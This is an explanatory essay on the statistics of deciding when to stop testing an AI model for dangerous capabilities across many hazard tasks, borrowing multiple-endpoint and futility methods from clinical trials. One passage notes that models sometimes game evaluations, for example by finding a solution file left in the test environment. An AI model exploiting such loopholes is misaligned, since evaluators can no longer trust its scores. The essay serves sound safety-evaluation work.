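# Deciding When to Stop Testing an AI Model for a Dangerous Capability That Any One of Many Tasks Could Reveal

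## Trial endpoints, hazard tasks and the rules that combine them

Dangerous-capability evaluations test AI models for abilities that could lead to serious harm, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Evaluators at AI companies, government institutes and independent organisations give a model a set of tasks that stand in for parts of a real attack. If the model succeeds at one, they have strong evidence of danger. If it fails, they can't tell at once whether it lacks the ability or they failed to bring it out, so they rewrite the prompt, add tools and try again. They have to stop at some point, but when any one of many tasks could reveal the danger, a report that the model lacks the capability is justified only if they had good reason to stop trying on every task.

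Medical statisticians have long worked on a similar problem. A clinical trial often measures several outcomes, and its designers must decide in advance whether the drug has to do well on all of them or on only one. They also have rules for abandoning a trial that looks unlikely to succeed. Little published work applies this theory to AI evaluation.

### Endpoints and errors in clinical trials

In a standard drug trial, half the participants get the drug, half get a placebo, and researchers compare the two groups' outcomes. Each outcome they compare is called an endpoint. It may be an event such as a stroke, a symptom such as pain, or a measure of function such as the ability to walk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ranks endpoints in its guidance to drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). Primary endpoints decide whether the trial has met its objective. Secondary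 endpoints can support that result or show further benefits, and exploratory endpoints are used for research and to generate new hypotheses.

Patients vary, so the treated group may do better by luck. Researchers use a hypothesis test to avoid mistaking luck for an effect of the drug. They start with a null hypothesis, usually that the drug has no effect on the endpoint, and reject it only if the results would be sufficiently unlikely if it were true. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error. In a drug trial, this means concluding that a drug works when it has no effect. Researchers cap the probability of this error at a level fixed beforehand, most often 5% for a test that looks for a difference in either direction and 2.5% for a test that looks only for benefit.

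A type II error is the opposite mistake, failing to show an effect that exists. Power is the probability that the trial succeeds when an effect of a specified size exists, and it increases with the number of participants. A trial with 80% power has a 20% chance of missing an effect of that size.

A test that does not reject the null hypothesis has not proved it. The FDA warns that the trial may have been too small, and five failed attempts at a task may likewise be too few to show that a model can't do it. In some vaccine trials, the regulator wants proof that the benefit reaches a minimum size, so statisticians build that minimum into the null hypothesis instead of using "no effect at all". AI evaluators need a similar minimum because they usually care whether a model succeeds often enough to matter.

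### When all endpoints must succeed, and when one is enough

Migraine causes headache pain, along with nausea or a painful sensitivity to light or sound. Under one approach in the FDA guidance, a drug for acute migraine counts as effective only if it increases both the proportion of patients with no headache pain two hours after the dose and the proportion free by then of their most bothersome other symptom. Endpoints that must all show an effect are called co-primary endpoints. Researchers also typically design combination vaccine trials to show success against each pathogen the vaccine targets. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* describes this requirement as an "all-or-none" rule.

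The FDA illustrates the opposite rule with a drug for burn wounds. The developers may not know beforehand whether it will make wounds close faster or reduce scarring, but either benefit would be clinically important by itself. They can make both outcomes primary and claim success if the drug improves at least one, in which case the outcomes are called alternative primary endpoints. The terminology is inconsistent. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* lists "dual primary endpoint", "at-least-one-approach" and "primary endpoint family" for the same idea, and some papers on phase II trials (mid-stage trials, usually small) call such endpoints "co-primary". The FDA keeps "co-primary" for endpoints that must all succeed, which is the safer usage.

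A trial with two endpoints needs more participants than a trial with one, whether the drug must succeed on both endpoints or on either. If either is enough, an ineffective drug has two chances to look effective by luck, so each test needs a stricter standard. Each test needs more power if both are required, because an effective drug then has two chances to fail. For an effect of half a standard deviation, with 80% power and a 5% limit on type I error, *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* gives a requirement of 64 participants per group with one endpoint, 78 when either of two is enough and 83 when both are required.

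Researchers can also avoid the choice by merging outcomes. A composite endpoint, common in heart trials, counts a patient once any one of several events occurs, such as a heart attack, a stroke or death. The trial then needs only one test, but the total can mislead if the drug acts mainly on the least important component. A multi-component endpoint combines several measurements within each patient. In trials of transplanted islet cells for type 1 diabetes, a patient may count as a responder only if they have normal blood-sugar control and no longer have episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

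*A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* objects to the "any one suffices" design in medical trials because a trial could formally succeed on one endpoint even if the drug did nothing for the other, or made it slightly worse. Doctors and regulators, it argues, don't weigh treatments that way. The objection is much weaker for hazards, because being bad at chemistry doesn't make a model that can help attack a power grid any less dangerous.

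### Stopping a trial early

An interim analysis is a planned look at the data while a trial is still running. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common guidelines for drug regulators. Its draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) describes two reasons to stop a trial at an interim analysis. The researchers may already have compelling evidence that the drug works, or the trial may have become unlikely to show that it does. A rule for stopping in the second case is called a futility rule. The ICH generally recommends that the people monitoring the trial be free to override futility rules, because the decision to stop often depends on information beyond the primary endpoint, such as safety data.

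Giving up wrongly has different consequences in drug trials and AI evaluations. If researchers wrongly stop a drug trial for futility, patients lose a useful drug. An evaluator who wrongly gives up on a hazard task moves a step closer to declaring the model free of a dangerous capability that it has.

### Elicitation, hazard tasks and success rates

Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a trained model can do. A group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), defines it as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, in order to measure them at the level the evaluation calls for. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists some of the techniques. Evaluators can:

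- write prompts that lead the model to break a problem into parts;
- give it a command line or internet access;
- have it produce many answers and keep the best;
- embed it in agent software that guides it through repeated rounds of work;
- set several copies of it to criticise one another.

They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Because gains can be that large, a model's failure under a plain prompt is weak evidence that it can't do a task.

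According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what potential misusers could manage. This commitment does not specify when to stop. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) propose that evaluators keep revising prompts, software and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and the returns diminish. Ideally, evaluators would continue as long as any known method would predictably bring a large improvement. This is sensible advice for one task, but it includes no error rate and does not address how the risk of stopping too soon adds up over twenty tasks. Goemans and colleagues leave it to future research to attach probabilities to the claims in a safety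 argument.

A hazard task is a test in which success would be evidence of a dangerous capability. Each task tests a pathway by which the model could cause or enable harm. In one pathway from the template by Goemans and colleagues, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators can't try that on a real power company, so they use stand-ins such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual way to argue from such tasks that a model is safe. A red team (people playing the attacker) works out strategies for causing harm and designs tasks that any model able to carry out those strategies could do. The team then finds that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning.

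An attempt is one fresh run at a task, scored as a success or a failure. The same model can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, because its output normally involves some random choice. Results still vary for technical reasons even when the setting that governs this randomness is at zero, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to run several trials of each item. The success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that would succeed in the long run. Evaluators have to infer it from observed results, such as three successes in forty attempts or none in ten.

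This rate differs from another common measure, pass@k, which is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The rate also depends on the model's prompt, tools and computing budget. Better elicitation can raise it, whereas more attempts with the same setup only make the estimate more precise.

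The threshold of concern is the success rate at which a pathway starts to matter, and it corresponds to the minimum worthwhile benefit in a vaccine trial. Goemans and colleagues would set thresholds by measuring how well people of different skill levels do the tasks without the model's help. A low success rate can be worrying if an attacker can easily retry and tell which attempt worked, but not if a single failure would expose the attacker.

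### The any-pathway rule and the example suite

Suppose there are *m* pathways. Write *p*ᵢ for the model's true success rate per attempt on pathway *i*, and *c* for the threshold of concern. A pathway is open if *p*ᵢ ≥ *c*. Under the any-pathway rule, the capability is present if at least one pathway is open:

present: *p*ᵢ ≥ *c* for at least one *i*, which is the same as max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ) ≥ *c*

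absent: *p*ᵢ < *c* for every *i*

Suppose a suite has 20 hazard tasks, one for each of 20 pathways, with a threshold of 10% and an error limit of 5%. If the model's true rate is 1% on nineteen of the tasks and 12% on the last, the capability is present, even though the average rate over the suite is only 1.55%. An evaluator who reported just the average would hide the task that exceeds the threshold.

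An evaluator clears a pathway by concluding from the results that it is not open, and clears the whole suite by concluding that no pathway in it is open. A false clearance is clearing a suite in which at least one pathway is open, and a false alarm is declaring the capability present when no pathway is open. The 5% limit applies to whichever error the evaluator's conclusion risks. For example, an evaluator who reports "absent" should have had at most a 5% chance of doing so if a pathway was open.

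To report "present", the evaluator needs convincing evidence from only one task, just as the maker of the burn drug needs to show only faster healing or less scarring. One success may not be convincing enough, because it shows that the rate is above zero but not that it reaches 10%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that models sometimes score by exploiting loopholes, for example by finding a solution file left in the test environment. Reporting "absent" is far harder, because the evaluator must show that the rate is below 10% on all 20 tasks. A task that nobody has tried hard enough counts against the claim, just as an unproven symptom does in the migraine trial. For "present", the null hypothesis is that no pathway is open, and the formal test is the union-intersection test. For "absent", the null hypothesis is that at least one pathway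 is open, and the formal test is the intersection-union test.

| Claim | What the evaluator must show | Trial it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Capability present | A success rate of 10% or more on at least one of the 20 tasks | Alternative primary endpoints, as for the burn drug |
| Capability absent | A success rate below 10% on every one of the 20 tasks | Co-primary endpoints, as for the migraine drug |

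## Union-intersection and intersection-union tests: which error grows with the number of tasks

To decide whether the capability is "present" or "absent", the evaluator uses the same results and runs 20 component tests for each claim, one per pathway. The evaluator claims "present" if any one of its tests supports it, so the chance of a wrong verdict grows with every task added to the suite. Claiming "absent" requires all 20 of its tests to support it, which keeps the chance of a wrong verdict at most 5% however long the suite gets.

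### The two tests in symbols

To claim "present", the evaluator must reject the hypothesis that no pathway is open:

H₀: *p*₁ < *c* and *p*₂ < *c* and … and *p*₂₀ < *c*

H₁: *p*ᵢ ≥ *c* for at least one *i*

The component test for pathway *i* has the null hypothesis *p*ᵢ < *c*, and the evaluator rejects H₀ as soon as one component test rejects. This is called a union-intersection test because H₀ is an intersection (all 20 statements must hold) and the results that lead to rejection form a union (any one of 20 outcomes is enough). *Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter of lecture notes from Purdue University, justifies the rule by noting that H₀ is false if any one of its statements is false.

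The method goes back to the statistician S. N. Roy, who used it in *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction* (1953) to build tests for data with several related measurements. Roy found these tests much easier to apply to small samples than the usual likelihood ratio tests. Roy called it the "Type I" method, a name unrelated to type I error.

To claim "absent", the evaluator must reject the opposite hypothesis:

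H₀: *p*₁ ≥ *c* or *p*₂ ≥ *c* or … or *p*₂₀ ≥ *c*

H₁: *p*ᵢ < *c* for every *i*

Here the null hypothesis is a union, and the evaluator uses an intersection-union test, which rejects it only if all 20 component tests reject. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger 1980, a technical report that became a journal article in 1982) proposed this test for quality control. Its example is upholstery fabric, for which an American standard sets nine requirements covering strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. The inspector tests each property separately and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Berger wanted to limit the "consumer's risk", the chance of accepting fabric that does not meet all nine requirements, which corresponds to false clearance in an evaluation suite.

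The names "union-intersection" and "intersection-union" are easy to confuse. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger corrects blog commenters who had credited him with the union-intersection method.

Two textbook cases illustrate the difference. In an ordinary two-sided test, the null hypothesis is that a mean equals some value, so it is neither higher nor lower. Researchers reject this hypothesis if the data contradict either half, so the two halves must share the 5% false-positive rate, usually as 2.5% each. In a bioequivalence trial, the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs neither much more nor much less of it than of the original. This also takes two one-sided tests, but both must succeed, so each may use the full 5%. Berger and J. C. Hsu set out the theory for these trials in 1996.

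### "Present": false alarms grow with the suite

In the FDA's example, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on each endpoint. If success on any one endpoint counts, the chance that the drug looks beneficial rises to about 5% with two independent endpoints, 7% with three and 22% with ten.

With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An evaluator who doesn't correct for the number of tests could therefore declare a harmless model dangerous more often than not.

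That is a worst case, with every pathway's true rate just below 10%, where each test errs most often. If the evaluator makes 40 attempts at each task, a 5% test requires at least 8 successes. This number comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of successes in independent attempts. A model with a 1% success rate on every task would almost never reach 8. Positive correlation between tasks also reduces the inflation. But an evaluator doesn't know the true rates beforehand, and models just under the threshold are the ones whose verdict is in doubt.

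The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error limit by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tasks gets 5%/20, or 0.25%. The chance that at least one test errs can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it stays within 20 × 0.25% = 5%, however the tasks are correlated. If the tests are independent, the actual chance is 4.9%, close to the limit. If they all tend to err together, it could be as low as 0.25%, and the correction would be far stricter than necessary.

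This raises the bar for each task. With 40 attempts, the evaluator now needs 11 successes instead of 8. A model whose true success rate on one task is 25%, two and a half times the threshold, would reach 8 successes 82% of the time but 11 only 42% of the time. Running more attempts can make up for this lower detection rate. An evaluator can also divide the 5% error rate unequally, as the FDA allows for endpoints of different importance, and give the largest shares to the most worrying pathways. The evaluator has to set these shares in the plan before testing starts.

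Sture Holm's 1979 procedure improves on Bonferroni by reusing some of the error allowance. It uses p-values, each of which is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. The evaluator sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/20. If it is below that threshold, the evaluator counts its pathway as open and compares the next p-value with 5%/19, the one after with 5%/18, and so on up to the full 5% for the last. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold and leaves that pathway and all later ones undecided.

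Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.10%, 0.26%, 0.27% and 2%. Bonferroni's fixed threshold is 0.25%, so only the first pathway counts as open. Holm's thresholds for the four, in order, are 0.250%, 0.263%, 0.278% and 0.294%, so only the first three pathways count as open.

The relaxation still keeps the chance of wrongly calling any closed pathway open at or below 5%. Suppose *k* pathways are in fact closed. When the evaluator first wrongly calls one of them open, all *k* are still being tested, so the threshold is at most 5%/*k*. An error therefore requires at least one of the *k* closed pathways to produce a p-value below 5%/*k*, and the chance of that is at most *k* × 5%/*k* = 5%.

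Holm's method doesn't change the verdict on the suite, though. Both methods set the first threshold at 0.25%, and if no task meets it, the evaluator can't report "present" under either. Holm only helps identify further open pathways after the evaluator has found one.

In *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, a submission to the FDA, the economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) ask why researchers should test endpoints one by one at all. A single direct test of "no effect anywhere" also controls the error and can be more powerful if a drug has small effects on many endpoints, but it doesn't show which endpoint responded.

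A simple direct test for the example suite counts successes across all tasks. With 10 independent attempts per task, or 200 in all, 28 successes are enough to reject "no pathway open" at 5%. If the model's true rate were 15% on every task, this pooled test would report "present" 68% of the time, while separate tests with Bonferroni's correction would do so only 18% of the time. But a model that always succeeds at one task and never at the others gets only 10 successes, so the pooled test always misses it, while the separate tests always catch it. Niehaus and colleagues likewise recommend using the largest single result when researchers expect a large effect on one endpoint but not on all, which is the case an evaluator must catch under the any-pathway rule.

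It isn't always obvious how many tests to count. The FDA points out that testing several doses, time points or patient subgroups inflates the error just as testing several endpoints does, if success in any one of them would support the claim. An evaluator who tries five agent setups on each of 20 tasks, and would report "present" based on any one of them, is running 100 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold for each test drops to 0.05%. On the other hand, Niehaus and colleagues note that at least one false positive is practically certain across all the FDA's decisions, and nobody thinks the agency should correct for that. They propose correcting within each decision instead. An evaluator who gives separate verdicts on cyberattacks and on pathogens could reasonably allow a 5% error rate for each, as long as nobody reads the two as a single statement about the model.

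### The regulators' objection

A correction such as Bonferroni's controls the error rate of the "any one endpoint suffices" rule, but some European statisticians and regulators still object to the rule. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation*, whose authors include staff of the European Medicines Agency and of the German and Finnish regulators, gives the example of a cancer trial with two primary endpoints. Complete remission can support early, provisional approval, and overall survival is supposed to confirm it later. The original plan split a 2.5% error limit into 0.2% for remission and 2.3% for survival.

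Under that plan, a drug that produced more remissions would count as a success even if it slightly shortened survival. The authors would instead require success on both endpoints and test each at the full 2.5% level. In their example this takes 478 patients instead of 496, since survival determines the size of the trial either way. Early approval becomes harder in their main version, where the chance of showing the remission effect at the early look is 57%, compared with 92% under the original plan. That look also comes about eight months sooner.

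Hazard pathways don't offset one another, so the objection gives no reason to drop the any-pathway rule. Part of it still applies, though, because hazard tasks are stand-ins, as remission is for survival. Researchers use remission because they can measure it sooner, but a drug that improves remission may not improve survival. Similarly, a correction lets an evaluator control the chance of being wrong about a model's success rate on a practice network, but not the chance that practice networks are a poor guide to real ones.

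### "Absent": why clearing the suite needs no correction

The remedy those regulators prefer is the intersection-union test, which tests every endpoint at the full significance level and requires all of them to pass. Berger gives a short proof that 20 such tests at 5% each can have a combined error of only 5%.

Let *C*ᵢ be the event that the evaluator's test clears pathway *i*, and let *C* be the event that the whole suite clears. The suite clears only if every pathway does, so *C* is the event that *C*₁, *C*₂, … and *C*₂₀ all happen. Suppose the capability is present, so that at least one pathway is open, and call it pathway *j*. Whenever *C* happens, *C*ⱼ must happen too. Therefore

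P(*C*) ≤ P(*C*ⱼ) ≤ 5%

The second step is the error limit of the test for pathway *j*. Falsely clearing the suite requires a mistake on that task, and such mistakes happen at most 5% of the time.

The bound doesn't depend on the other 19 tasks. They may be easy or hard, and their results may be independent of pathway *j*'s or perfectly correlated with them. Adding 180 more tasks wouldn't change the bound either. Berger saw this as a practical advantage because some of the fabric measurements are counts and others are continuous, some are probably correlated, and a realistic joint model of all nine would be very hard to write down. Evaluators have no good joint model of their tasks either. They do need each component test to have an error rate of at most 5%, and a fault common to all the tasks could push those rates higher.

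Berger also proved that the bound is tight. The worst case is a product that barely fails one standard and is excellent on all the others. In the example suite, this is a model with a 10% success rate on one task and 0% on the other nineteen. Those nineteen always clear, so the suite clears whenever the test on the remaining task errs, which happens 5% of the time, or as close to that as whole numbers of attempts allow. More open pathways make a false clearance less likely. If two are open and their results are independent, both tests have to err, and the chance of that is at most 0.25%.

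Berger drew on a 1952 theorem by Erich Lehmann to show that, under certain conditions, no monotone test can clear more harmless models than the standard test without also allowing more false clearances. A test is monotone if, whenever one set of scores on the hazard tasks clears a model, any set with no higher score on any task does too. Statisticians have since found more powerful tests. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed one for normally distributed data that has the same error limit as the standard test and always has more power. Where Lehmann's theorem applies, such a test cannot be monotone. An evaluator who used it would in some cases clear one model and refuse to clear another that scored no higher on any hazard task, which would be hard to defend to a regulator despite the gain in power.

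In an intersection-union test, the chance of failing to clear a harmless model grows with the number of tasks. In the FDA's example, a drug works on two independent endpoints and the trial has 80% power for each, so it succeeds on both only 64% of the time. Suppose each of the 20 tests in the example suite has a 95% chance of clearing a pathway that is closed. The chance that all 20 clear is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the evaluator fails to clear a harmless model 64% of the time. Clearing it 80% of the time would require 98.9% power in each test.

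The 64% is the same number as before, but it is a false alarm rate only if someone treats "not cleared" as "dangerous". An evaluator who can't clear a suite has not shown that the capability is present, and can report that the question is open or do more work.

### The case for relaxing each limit

That loss of power has led people to argue that the all-must-pass rule is too strict. *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints* (Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues, 2007), a report from an expert team of the American drug industry's trade association, addresses the problem of regulators requiring a significant effect on several endpoints, each at the 2.5% level. The FDA calls suggestions to compensate by raising a 5% limit to 6% or 7% per endpoint "not acceptable" because this would weaken the evidence on each important aspect of the disease.

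Niehaus and colleagues give the clearest argument for relaxing the significance level of each test. If a drug must pass two independent tests at the 2.5% level, a drug that does nothing passes both with probability 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.0625%, which is one-fortieth of the 2.5% the regulator intended. If each test instead used the square root of 0.025, about 15.8%, a useless drug would pass both 2.5% of the time, and an effective drug would have a much better chance of passing. They add that the right adjustment depends on how the tests are correlated.

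The arithmetic is correct only for a drug that has no effect on either endpoint. The null hypothesis for co-primary endpoints is that the drug lacks an effect on *at least one* of them. A migraine drug might relieve pain very well but do nothing for nausea. It would pass the pain test almost every time, so its chance of approval would be roughly the false positive rate of the nausea test, which is 2.5% under the FDA's rule and 15.8% under the relaxed one. Knowing the correlation doesn't help, because approval depends almost entirely on the nausea test.

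The problem is much worse with 20 tasks. For 20 independent tests to have a combined error of 5% when every pathway is open, each test can have an error rate of up to 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. A model at the threshold, with a 10% success rate, fails two attempts in a row with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. That is below 86%, so two failures would be enough to clear each task, and 40 would clear the suite. If exactly one pathway is open, with a 10% success rate, and the model can't do the other tasks at all, the evaluator would miss it 81% of the time. Even a model that solves the one task on half of its attempts would be cleared 25% of the time.

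The table gives the chance of false clearance for different numbers of open pathways, assuming that results are independent and that the success rate is 10% on each open pathway and zero on each closed one.

| Open pathways | 5% limit per task | Relaxed limit (two failed attempts per task) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 5% | 81% |
| 2 | at most 0.25% | 66% |
| 5 | below 0.0001% | 35% |
| 10 | below 0.0001% | 12% |
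| 15 | below 0.0001% | 4% |
| 20 | below 0.0001% | 1.5% |

The relaxed rule guarantees an error rate of at most 5% only if at least 15 of the 20 pathways are open. If evaluators knew that a model able to follow one pathway could follow nearly all of them, they could rely on the rule, but they also wouldn't need 20 tasks, because a proper test of one pathway would be enough. Evaluators usually test many pathways because the dangerous one may be an exception, and in that case the relaxed rule doesn't guarantee the 5% limit.

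### Clearing the suite and clearing single pathways

The exemption from correction covers only the statement that no pathway in the suite is open. Evaluators will often want to report on individual pathways instead. If 16 of the 20 tests clear and four don't, they may say that 16 pathways are closed and that work continues on the rest. Each of those 16 statements could be wrong, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of statements, just as it does for false alarms. If a model has all 20 pathways open right at the threshold, the chance that 20 independent tests at 5% all err, and so clear the suite, is negligible. But the chance that at least one errs, and the evaluator lists an open pathway as closed, is 64%.

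Partial lists therefore need a Bonferroni or Holm correction, this time with p-values for the hypothesis that a pathway is open. Under Bonferroni's 0.25% limit, each task needs about twice as many failed attempts as under a 5% limit. An evaluator who reports only on the suite as a whole doesn't need the extra attempts. If the suite clears, the evaluator can also report that each of its 20 pathways is closed without increasing the risk of error. If any of those 20 statements is false, some pathway is open, and the suite had at most a 5% chance of clearing.

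Yosef Hochberg's 1988 procedure lets an evaluator first try to close all 20 pathways and, if that fails, try to close some of them. It uses the same thresholds as Holm's procedure but starts from the largest p-value. If that is below 5%, all 20 pathways count as closed, so the first step is the intersection-union test. If not, the evaluator sets that pathway aside and compares the second-largest p-value with 2.5%, the third-largest with 1.67%, and so on. Once a p-value falls below its threshold, that pathway and all those with smaller p-values count as closed. With one p-value of 30% and nineteen of 2%, Hochberg's procedure closes nineteen pathways and Holm's closes none. According to the FDA, Hochberg's procedure is reliable for independent tests and usually for positively correlated ones, but it can exceed its error limit when some correlations are negative. Neither Holm's procedure nor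 the intersection-union test alone has this limitation.

The guarantee for the suite also depends on testing each pathway once, under a rule fixed beforehand. The FDA warns that changes to the planned analysis can bring the multiplicity problem back, and in a hazard suite, reruns could do this. For example, a task might fail to clear, the evaluator might blame a faulty environment, and a new test might then clear it. If the evaluator counts only the second result, the open pathway has had two chances to be wrongly cleared, and the risk of that rises from 5% to 9.75%. With up to five tests per task, it is 23%. In Berger's proof, the limit for the whole suite is the limit for the one open pathway, so the suite's risk of false clearance also rises to 23%.

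## Futility rules for several endpoints at interim analyses

Evaluators usually watch a suite's results as it runs, give up on tasks that seem hopeless and spend the time on others. Clinical researchers do much the same at interim analyses. When a trial has several endpoints, its futility rule follows from its success rule. A trial can stop as soon as one endpoint is hopeless if the drug must succeed on all of them, but if success on any one is enough, it should continue until all are hopeless.

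An evaluator with 20 tasks applies both rules at once. If the model's results on a task are poor enough, they clear its pathway, and if they are good enough, they confirm that the pathway is open. The evaluator can report "absent" only after clearing all 20 pathways, so confirming one makes that report hopeless. Confirming one is enough to report "present", so that report becomes hopeless only when all 20 have been cleared.

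Stopping a drug trial for futility can't cause a type I error, but an evaluator who gives up on all 20 tasks then reports the capability as "absent", which could be wrong. The evidence for giving up therefore has to meet the 5% limit, even if further attempts already look unlikely to succeed.

### When every endpoint must succeed

Schüler, Kieser and Rauch (2017), in *Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints*, studied trials with one interim analysis. When the drug must succeed on both endpoints, their procedure is:

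1. At the interim analysis, stop and declare success if both p-values are at or below an early success limit.
2. Stop for futility if either p-value is at or above its futility boundary.
3. Otherwise continue to the end, and declare success only if both p-values, now calculated from all the data, are at or below a final limit.

The p-values are one-sided, so 0.5 means the treated and untreated groups did equally well, and lower values favour the drug. Researchers often use 0.5 as the futility boundary, which stops the trial if the drug has shown no benefit so far. A boundary of 0.2 would end many trials of good drugs, and one of 0.8 would let most trials of poor drugs continue.

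Schüler and colleagues set two limits on the futility boundary. The first is on the loss of power compared with a trial that never stops for futility. The second, which matters most for an evaluator, is on the probability of a wrong stop, meaning a stop when the drug is as good as the researchers had hoped. Among the boundaries that meet both limits, they pick the one with the highest probability of a correct stop, meaning a stop when the drug's effect is too small to be worth pursuing.

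A binding futility rule requires researchers to stop once the results cross the boundary, while a non-binding rule lets them continue, perhaps because new outside evidence suggests that the boundary was too strict. A binding rule ends some trials in which a useless drug would later have succeeded by luck, so the designers can relax the success limits slightly and still keep the type I error within bounds. If the limits are relaxed and the researchers then ignore the rule, that guarantee is lost. Most trials therefore use non-binding rules and don't relax the success limits. Schüler and colleagues don't relax them either, but they analyse binding rules because nobody can calculate the performance of a rule that people may ignore.

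An evaluator can safely override a clearing rule only by continuing to test a task that has already met it. The extra testing doesn't increase the risk of false clearance as long as later successes still count, whereas giving up on a task before it meets the rule does increase that risk.

Schüler and colleagues tested their method on simulated trials modelled on RENAAL, a trial of the drug losartan in patients with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease. One endpoint was a composite of death, end-stage kidney disease and a doubling of blood creatinine, which indicates failing kidneys, and the other was death alone. They assumed that patients not given losartan would have composite events at 1.39 times the rate of treated patients and would die at 1.35 times the rate. They chose the figure for death themselves because the trial's planners hadn't published one.

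With 90% power and a 2.5% limit on type I error, a trial needed 1,260 patients if it had to succeed on both endpoints and 730 if it was judged on the composite alone. The researchers placed the interim analysis halfway through the trial, allowed a power loss of at most five percentage points and capped wrong stops at 2.5%. They counted a stop as correct if untreated patients died at no more than 1.2 times the rate of treated ones, and simulated 10,000 trials for each scenario.

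| Success rule | Futility boundaries (composite, death) | Correct stops | Wrong stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both endpoints | 0.43, 0.44 (optimised) | 11.7% | 2.5% |
| Both endpoints | 0.50, 0.50 (customary) | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Composite only | 0.69, 0.65 (optimised) | 8.5% | at most 2.5% |
| Composite only | 0.50, 0.50 (customary) | 15.8% | 6% |

In the "composite only" design, poor results on death could still stop the trial, even though death was not part of the definition of success. The usual boundary of 0.5 was slightly too lenient when both endpoints had to succeed and much too strict when only the composite had to. A boundary that works under one success rule may therefore not suit another.

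When the ratio was exactly 1.2, the hardest case to recognise, even the optimised rule stopped only about one in nine of the trials that it should have stopped. The share rises as the drug's effect shrinks, but a single look halfway through still doesn't separate weak effects from good ones very well if wrong stops have to be rare. An evaluator who insists on a low risk of false clearance should likewise expect to often keep working on tasks that turn out to be harmless.

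### Ways of monitoring two endpoints

The p-value boundary uses only the results so far, but researchers can also estimate how the trial is likely to end. Conditional power is the chance of final success given the data so far and an assumed true effect. Predictive power averages that chance over a range of plausible effects. Asakura, Evans and Hamasaki, in *Interim Monitoring for Futility in Clinical Trials With Two Co-Primary Endpoints*, prefer to predict the effect sizes themselves, with intervals that show how precise the final estimates would be. The monitoring committee can then see whether an endpoint is heading for no effect or for a useful effect that the trial is too small to prove, which a single probability of success would not distinguish.

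For an evaluator, that distinction is between a task the model never comes close to completing and one it sometimes completes. Predictions can help decide what to test the next day. They can't show that a pathway is safe, because a low chance of confirming danger with the remaining budget may only mean that the budget is small.

Researchers must also decide whether the endpoints have to pass at the same look. In the procedure from Schüler and colleagues, an early success requires both p-values to be low at the interim analysis. Hamasaki (2017), in *Multiplicity considerations in design, data monitoring and analysis of clinical trials*, compares three more flexible strategies:

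- monitor both endpoints, and let each pass at whichever look it first meets its limit;
- monitor the faster endpoint first, and test the slower one only after the faster one has passed;
- monitor only the faster endpoint early, and leave the slower one to the final analysis.

Hamasaki applied them to the design of ICON7, a trial of bevacizumab for ovarian cancer, with time to disease progression as the faster endpoint and overall survival as the slower. If the two outcomes are uncorrelated, a trial with no interim analysis needs 1,628 participants and 784 deaths. When the endpoints can pass at different analyses, the maximum rises to 1,638 participants, but a decision needs only 689 deaths on average. The second strategy needs an average of 707 deaths. The third needs 785, about as many as a trial with no interim analysis, because it never tests survival early.

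### When any one endpoint is enough

Early cancer trials often give every patient the new treatment and compare the response rate with a fixed minimum. The Bayesian optimal phase II design (BOP2), which Zhou, Lee and Yuan introduced in *BOP2* (2017), suits such trials and can handle several endpoints. *BOP2-DC* (2021) reported more than 40 ongoing trials using it at one American hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center.

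At each look, the researchers combine the results with a weak prior assumption and calculate the probability that the true response rate exceeds the minimum. This is the posterior probability. The endpoint counts as futile if

P(rate > minimum, given the data) < λ(*n*/*N*)^γ

where *n* is the number of patients so far, *N* is the planned total, and λ and γ are constants that the designers tune by calculation or simulation before the trial. The cutoff on the right rises as patients enrol, so the trial demands more of the drug as evidence builds up. An older design, which *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* compares with BOP2, keeps the cutoff constant.

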